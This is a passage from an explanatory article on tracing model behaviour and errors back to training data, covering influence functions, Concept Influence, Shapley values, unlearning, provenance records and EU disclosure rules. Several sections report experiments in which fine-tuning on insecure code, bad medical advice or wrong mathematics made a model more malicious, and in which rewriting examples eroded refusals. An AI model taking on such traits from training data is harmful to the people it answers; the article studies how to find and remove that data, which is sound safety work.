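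The second model lost 261 of the facts but kept about 400. Its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, which implies that it also gained about 160 facts that the first model had missed. Some of these gains may have come from removing competing answers. For instance, a model that has lost most of its information about Warsaw is less likely to name that city as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also explain some of the losses and gains, since each model was trained only once.

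The 261 lost facts are the best test of the influence scores, because the removed sentences appear to have caused the correct answers. Even for these facts, only 19 per cent of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned both names, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

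A sentence that mentions only one name may still have contributed to the answer, so its high score may not be a mistake. But the top-ranked documents in an influence ranking aren't citations for the answer, and finding citations by word search doesn't show what would happen if those documents were removed from the training data.

### Attributing a direction inside the model

An influence score for one answer also reflects the answer's incidental wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces a broader trait, such as malice or flattery, to training data by using a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait. The direction is found with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features people can often interpret.

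Suppose a(x) is the list of activations in one layer for a test prompt x, and v is the direction for the trait. Their product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is active. Using this as the output f in the influence function gives

influence of z on the trait = −∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This method replaces the standard method's first factor, the gradient of the loss on one answer, with the gradient of the trait's activation. The training example's gradient and the inverse Hessian stay the same, so the calculation takes about as long.

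In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by meaning, then added up the influence scores in each group. The top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking under the standard scores, but oppression, conspiracy theories and crime under the new ones. The second set came mostly from the harmful half of the training data.

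For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the harmful half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or incorrect mathematics. Another language model rated the fine-tuned model's answers for malice. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered the malice rating substantially on every dataset, and the new scores worked better than standard influence scores.

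The reverse test also worked. In their summary, Kowal and colleagues report a malice score of about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, and about 10 after training on only the most influential examples. Removing whole groups of examples with similar meanings also changed the trait more when the researchers used the new scores to choose the groups.

Grouping documents by meaning can reveal a harmful theme that runs through several archives, which testing the removal of one archive at a time might miss. Grouping doesn't show which archives the documents came from, so developers still need provenance records.

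A faster shortcut scores each example by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the example itself activates the trait. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. Kowal and colleagues used it on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations. A model trained on the 5 per cent of examples that the shortcut rated safest had a malice score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on the full dataset, and was no worse at following instructions.

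The shortcut measures how closely an example resembles the trait, without accounting for how training on it would change the weights. It can therefore miss harmful data that doesn't resemble the trait. The incorrect mathematics, for example, doesn't look malicious, even if training on it makes the model more malicious.

This approach could also be useful for video models, since Kneifl and colleagues found a direction in the activations that controls which way a ball rolls. Tracing that direction to the training data, instead of tracing the pixels of one faulty video, might show which clips led a model to reverse the ball's motion.

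### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Kowal and colleagues knew that half of each main dataset was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning data are less clear-cut, and influence scores have often done worse on them. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly across a range of tasks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the scores were picking the wrong examples or whether deleting examples was a weak way to change a model.

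They mainly studied whether a model declines to answer when a question has no reliable answer. For four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to find the training examples that should most encourage or discourage this behaviour. They selected 2.5 per cent of the data and retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting only their responses. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

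Deleting or reweighting the selected examples had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting them had much larger effects in the intended direction, and worked better than rewriting random examples. Repeating the experiment with refusals of harmful requests gave similar results. The table shows one model's safety scores on the HarmBench test, where higher is better. The model scored 0.841 when trained on unchanged data.

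| Change to the training examples | Scored as encouraging refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of these examples slightly lowered the model's safety score, though it should have raised it if the influence scores were right. Deleting them lowered the score less than deleting random examples did. Rewriting them to comply had by far the largest effect, but rewriting random examples the same way also did a lot of damage.

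When rewriting succeeds, it shows that the scores identified places where new responses would have a large effect, but not that the original examples caused the behaviour. In the cart example, deleting one correct reading of 2.0 changes the prediction from 9.0 to 9.33. Replacing it with a reading of 10 changes the prediction to 17, but the extra error comes from the new value. Luo and colleagues likewise say that rewriting shouldn't count as a test of the original influence estimate, because it changes the example's gradient.

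If deleting examples doesn't change the behaviour, that doesn't rule them out as a cause either. Deleting 2.5 per cent of the distances for Paris would remove 126 examples and leave 4,919, which would still be enough to locate the city. The behaviour may also come from pretraining, and changing the fine-tuning data wouldn't remove that source. But if deleting the selected examples has no more effect than deleting random ones, developers have no good evidence that the selected examples are responsible.

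Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5 per cent of their data, chosen with EK-FAC, and saw clear effects. One likely reason for the difference is that they trained their models from scratch, so the models learned grammar only from the corpus being edited. Luo and colleagues started with models already trained on vast amounts of other text. Running the same deletion test on a model trained from scratch, before and after a separate round of pretraining, would show how much that earlier training matters.

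Rewriting is also less useful for repairing a world model. Developers can decide how an assistant should answer a question, but a robot clip records what happened after an action. Changing the recorded outcome would make the clip inaccurate, unless the record was already wrong.

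## Naming the source: tests in which the origin of every example is known

Luo and colleagues could rewrite particular examples because they had access to the whole fine-tuning set. Developers who have trained one world model on many archives often need to know only which archive to repair or drop. Whether that question has an answer depends partly on how much the archives overlap.

### Two logs with the same fault

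Suppose the cart's training data also include log C, which, like log B, holds one false reading of 3.0. The model now averages three readings of 2.0 and two of 3.0, so it learns a distance of 2.4 per unit of push.

| Training data | Learned distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Log A | 2.00 | 0 |
| Logs A and B | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Logs A and C | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Logs A, B and C | 2.40 | 0.40 |

Removing log B or log C alone cuts the error by 0.15, but removing both cuts it by 0.40, more than the two separate cuts combined. Single removals understate the joint effect because the remaining log still causes most of the error. FourCastNet's training data overlapped in a similar way, since strong storms from one ocean partly made up for those missing from another.

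The Shapley value, which Li and colleagues used to divide blame among the steps of a run, can also divide it among sources. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes it as the leave-one-out effect averaged over all subsets of the data. When the training data starts with log A, adding log B raises the error by 0.25 if log C has not yet been added and by 0.15 if it has, for an average of 0.20. Log C gets the same share, so the two shares add up to the whole error.

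The survey also covers interaction indices, which compare a group's effect with the sum of its members' effects. For B and C, the index is 0.40 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.10. A negative value suggests overlap, so results from single removals may be unreliable.

The drawback is that ten sources have 1,024 combinations, so training five models on each combination takes 5,120 runs. Removing one source at a time takes only 55, including five runs on the full data. Researchers can reduce the larger number by sampling some of the orders in which sources are added instead of trying them all.

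### What Shapley's rule counts as fair

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, list the four conditions that uniquely define the Shapley value. A source that never changes the result gets a share of zero, and two sources that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares. If an error is the sum of two parts, a source's shares of the parts add up to its share of the whole. The shares of all the sources add up to the total.

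These conditions are choices about fairness. If log C is a copy of log B, the rule still splits the blame equally, although an investigator might hold whoever recorded B accountable for both.

The result also depends on what counts as a source. The share of 0.20 assumes that log A is always in the training data. Suppose instead that A also counts as a source, and that a model with no data predicts that the cart won't move, an error of 2.0. B's average contribution is then −0.24, so the faulty log appears to reduce the error. This happens because B comes first in some orders, and a model that has learned 3.0 from B is closer to the truth than one that has learned nothing. Lee and colleagues point out that Shapley values emphasise very small training sets, on which a large model may not produce anything meaningful.

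The split of blame also depends on how owners divide their data into files. Suppose two archives contain the same faulty weather map, and one copy is enough to cause the whole error. Each archive gets half the blame. If the second archive has two copies of the map and its owner publishes them as separate files, each of the three sources gets a third, so that owner's share rises to two-thirds. Lee and colleagues call this a "shell company attack", because an owner who is paid for useful data could earn more by splitting a dataset. When the shares are blame, owners would instead gain by merging their files.

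To fix this, they calculate the Shapley value of every example and add up the values within each source. The owner with two copies of the map then gets two-thirds either way. They prove that this is the only rule that meets their versions of the four conditions and keeps a source's share the same however the remaining data are grouped.

Scoring examples individually can still hide a widespread fault. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) proves that when any one member of a cluster is enough to produce the cluster's full effect, each member's Shapley value is that effect divided by the size of the cluster. If 1,000 such examples repeat the faulty map, each is assigned a thousandth of the effect and may rank below an example with a minor fault that occurs only once.

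### Artificial tables with recorded origins

Researchers can check whether scores point to the right kind of data only if they know where each training example came from. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) built such a training set for a tabular foundation model, a network that predicts a missing column in a new table after seeing some completed rows. Such models learn mostly from artificial tables.

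A generator called O'PRIOR made 5,000 small prediction tasks and recorded how it made each one. The record includes the structure of the data and whether the task had missing values, hidden common causes, misleading shortcuts, or a shift between the example rows and the rows to predict. The researchers generated the tasks once and kept the set fixed, so a task they removed could not come back in another form during retraining.

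They trained a small model on these tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. To induce failures, they altered the test data by deleting values, shifting the inputs or adding shortcuts, each at several levels of severity. At each level they recalculated how much every training task influenced the model's performance. The model and its training data stayed the same throughout.

Bouadi and colleagues report that influence tended to shift towards matching tasks as a failure became more severe, with rank correlations of at least 0.63 over four or more levels of severity. This is modest evidence, since a random ordering of four levels would reach 0.6 about one time in five. They also report that for some failures the response was weak or no different from the controls.

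Across the full ranking, the scores separated matching tasks from the rest only slightly better than guessing (0.55 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5). The top of the ranking was more informative. Shortcut tasks were 1.6 times as common in the influence function's top 5 per cent as in the whole set.

Retraining without the highest-scoring 5 per cent of tasks, or 250 tasks, lowered average performance by 0.013 on the same kind of scale. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random choices, and removing the lowest-scoring tasks raised it by 0.003. The scores therefore identified tasks that improved performance, though the effect was small. Removing twice as many of the highest-scoring tasks lowered performance by 0.012, no more than removing 250 did.

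The next table compares four methods. The last two columns show how much more performance fell after the researchers removed a method's top tasks than after they removed the same number at random. For the middle column, they removed only shortcut tasks and tested the model on data with shortcuts.

| Method | Shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to the whole set | Extra loss, shortcut tasks only | Extra loss, all tasks |
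|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1.60 times | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| TracIn | 1.81 times | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| TRAK | 1.10 times | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 1.00 times | −0.002 | −0.005 |

TracIn found the most tasks with the right label, but the influence function was better at finding tasks whose removal affected the result. A method can therefore identify the right kind of source without finding the examples that affect the result. The labels also do not always identify the cause, because one task can have missing values, a shortcut and a shift at once.

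The top tasks helped the model, since performance fell without them. This matters for fault-finding because the experiment shows which training data helped the model when the test data became difficult, not which data caused it to make a mistake.

One result favours working with sources instead of single examples. When the researchers repeated the influence calculation with different seeds and checkpoints, the rankings of single tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.85. When they summed the scores by kind of task, the average correlation rose to 0.91.

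### Forgetting a group instead of retraining

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing a whole group from the training data without retraining from scratch. It uses unlearning, training a finished model a little further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

Their method works on diffusion models for images. To forget a group, the program adds noise to one of the group's images and finds images from other groups that could have produced a similar noisy picture. It then trains the model to remove the noise in a way that leads towards those images. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on the other groups close to the original model's. The program does this separately for each group, then calculates

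score of group k for image x = L(x; original model) − L(x; model that has forgotten k)

where L is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the image. A high score means that the image became much less probable once the model had forgotten the group.

To check GUDA's scores, Murata and colleagues trained ten models from scratch on CIFAR-10, each with a different one of the ten image classes left out. They then generated 2,048 images with a model trained on all ten classes. For each image, they compared the class GUDA ranked as most influential with the class found to be most influential by retraining. Guessing would pick the right class 10 per cent of the time.

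| Method | Agreement with retraining | Total time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| DAS, a gradient-based method | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| Visual similarity | 66.2% | Under a minute |
| TRAK, summed over each class | 11.8% | 31 hours |
| Retraining | – | 208 hours |

GUDA took about a hundredth as long as retraining. It beat DAS by only about one percentage point. Visual similarity also did well, probably because a generated image of a horse usually depends most on the training images of horses.

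A harder test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pretrained image generator that the researchers fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles. With 16 styles as candidates, GUDA agreed with retraining on 45.6 per cent of 320 images, compared with 33.8 per cent for visual similarity. Retraining here meant repeating the fine-tuning without one style, so the generator kept whatever it had learned about that style in pretraining.

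GUDA is much less reliable below the top of the ranking. Across all groups, its rank correlation with retraining was 0.27 for the classes and 0.24 for the styles. But it tolerates some errors in the records. When the researchers put 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images into the wrong groups and retrained the comparison models on the same faulty grouping, agreement fell only from 72.7 to 67.3 per cent.

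GUDA has two further problems for a developer looking for the source of an error. It imitates the removal of one group at a time, so it would understate the effect of overlapping sources, as single removals do for logs B and C. The term that preserves the model's other predictions could also preserve the error. In the cart example, the full model is also wrong about the pushes in log A. Unlearning log B while matching the full model's predictions for log A would keep the distance close to 2.4, whereas retraining without log B would lower it to 2.25. Murata and colleagues acknowledge that the preservation term biases the result away from true retraining, but they don't discuss errors of this kind.

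### Gradients saved during training

Most attribution methods calculate gradients for the training examples after training has finished. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) saves compressed gradients during training and records which file each example came from. This lengthened fine-tuning by 2.6 per cent for a language model with a billion weights.

A separate experiment tested whether the saved records could identify the source table behind a prediction. It used four real datasets on criminal reoffending (COMPAS), home credit, personal loans and bank marketing. The method requires knowing which columns are linked to each source. For each source, it multiplies the prediction's dependence on that source's columns by the influence from training rows assigned to that source, adjusted for how common the source is.

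Nautiyal decided in advance that the method would pass only if it ranked the right source first at least 10 percentage points more often than guessing and at least 5 points more often than the best trivial method. The table compares the method with a simpler score that uses only the first factor, the dependence on a source's columns.

| Data | Traceprop | Column dependence only | Difference in points |
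|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.630 | 0.466 | +16.4 |
| Home Credit | 0.567 | 0.524 | +4.2 |
| Lending Club | 0.670 | 0.619 | +5.0 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.481 | 0.503 | −2.2 |

Nautiyal reports that Traceprop passed the test on the first three collections. On Home Credit, it beat the simpler score by less than 5 points, so it passed there only if the simpler score doesn't count as a trivial method. The simpler score uses only the finished model and the test case, with no training examples, and it accounts for most of the accuracy. Nautiyal notes that the three successful collections combine data from several real sources, while Bank Marketing is a single survey that was divided up afterwards.

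These figures measure how often the method identified the expected source, not whether removing that source and retraining would reduce an error. In another of Nautiyal's tests, influence scores were no better at finding mislabelled examples than the size of each example's own gradient, which takes less work to calculate.

### What the same test would need on a world model

These models work on tables, still images or text, and none predicts what follows an action, so none is a world model of a physical environment. Running a comparable test on a world model would require building a suitable dataset, but not a new attribution method.

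The training data for such a test could come from ten simulators of the same robot arm, each of which attaches its own label to every clip it produces. Two simulators might have the same wrong friction, to test how a method handles overlapping sources, and a third might record every action one step late. One situation should be missing from all ten. A good method should give no source a high score for errors in that situation.

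The researchers would fix the dataset, train a small world model several times with different seeds, and choose errors from single predictions and from late in rollouts. People who didn't know which simulators were faulty would calculate the scores. Others would retrain the model without each source and without each pair of sources. Together with the full dataset, that makes 56 training sets, or 280 runs with five seeds each. Removing equal numbers of random clips would add more runs.

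This is feasible for models as small as some of Kang and colleagues' video models. Hansen and Wang's dataset is another starting point, because every recording belongs to one of 210 labelled tasks, each with a simulator. But the tasks differ greatly, so the experimenters would have to add sources that overlap.

### Records that survive data processing

These tests require each example to keep a label of its origin until training. Traceprop's export format lists the source file, the row numbers and the processing steps. A world model's developers would also want to know which sensor or simulator version produced a recording, who or what chose the actions, and how often training sampled the clip. Ordinary data preparation can destroy some of this information.

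Deduplication keeps one of several near-identical examples and deletes the rest. To find out what a model would have learned without a particular log, developers therefore have to remove that log from the raw data and run the deduplication again. Suppose log C is a copy of log B, the program deletes C, and the model learns 2.25. Removing B from the deduplicated data appears to fix the error completely, but if the developers had never acquired B, the program would have kept C and the model would still have learned 2.25. To run this test, they need to keep either the deleted copies or a list of every origin of each surviving example.

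Filtering can create a gap in the training data that looks like a fault in the sources. If a quality filter deletes clips of failed grasps, the model may learn to expect grasps to succeed, even though the original archives contained plenty of failures. Developers can see this only if they record what the filter removed and why.

Relabelling gives an example two origins. When a program infers the action in an archived robot video, the images come from the archive and the action label comes from the program. A mistake in the program may affect every archive it has processed, so removing the archives one at a time could fail to reveal the cause.

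Flaws are harder to trace when the training data came from another model. Suppose developers use the cart model that learned 2.4 to generate 1,000 new readings, then train a second model on those alone. The second model also learns 2.4, but its training data contain no log B to remove. Its records identify only the first model as the source, so a developer would need the first model's records to trace the value further. ERA5 poses a similar problem without any AI, because its maps combine observations with a physical model. Christensen and colleagues could explain the false temperatures in Ethiopia only by examining how ERA5 had treated late weather reports.

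### What the EU's public summaries disclose

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal records. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's minimum contents. This requirement may not cover a specialised weather or robot model, but it could cover a general video model.

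| Kind of data | Required disclosure |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of those that exceed 3% of the public data of that type, such as video; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and their types |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites the company scraped | A description, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) |
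| Data from users | Whether the company used any, their types, and the services they came from |
| Data generated by AI models | Types, names of general-purpose models on the market, and information about any others |

Such a summary can list some possible sources of an error, but it isn't detailed enough to show which one was responsible. The template requires only the total amount of each type of data, given as one of three ranges, and the middle range for video runs from 10,000 to 1 million hours. A public dataset that makes up 2 per cent of the public video can go unnamed, and so can a robot company's licensed logs. The summary also doesn't link individual clips to their origins.

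The template also excludes AI-written descriptions of images from its section on synthetic data, so a fault introduced by relabelling might not appear at all. The European Commission wrote the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights while protecting trade secrets, and finding the causes of model errors was not a main aim.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, their article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that the leading developers still hadn't published any. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

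A summary can score well for transparency and still reveal little about individual sources. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Bria AI's summary 87 per cent for transparency, although the template doesn't require Bria to name the licensed data, which is all it trained its model on. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that such disclosure rules, including California's, also leave out the practices and reasoning that shape a dataset. For someone tracing an error, the missing information includes decisions about which clips to delete or relabel.
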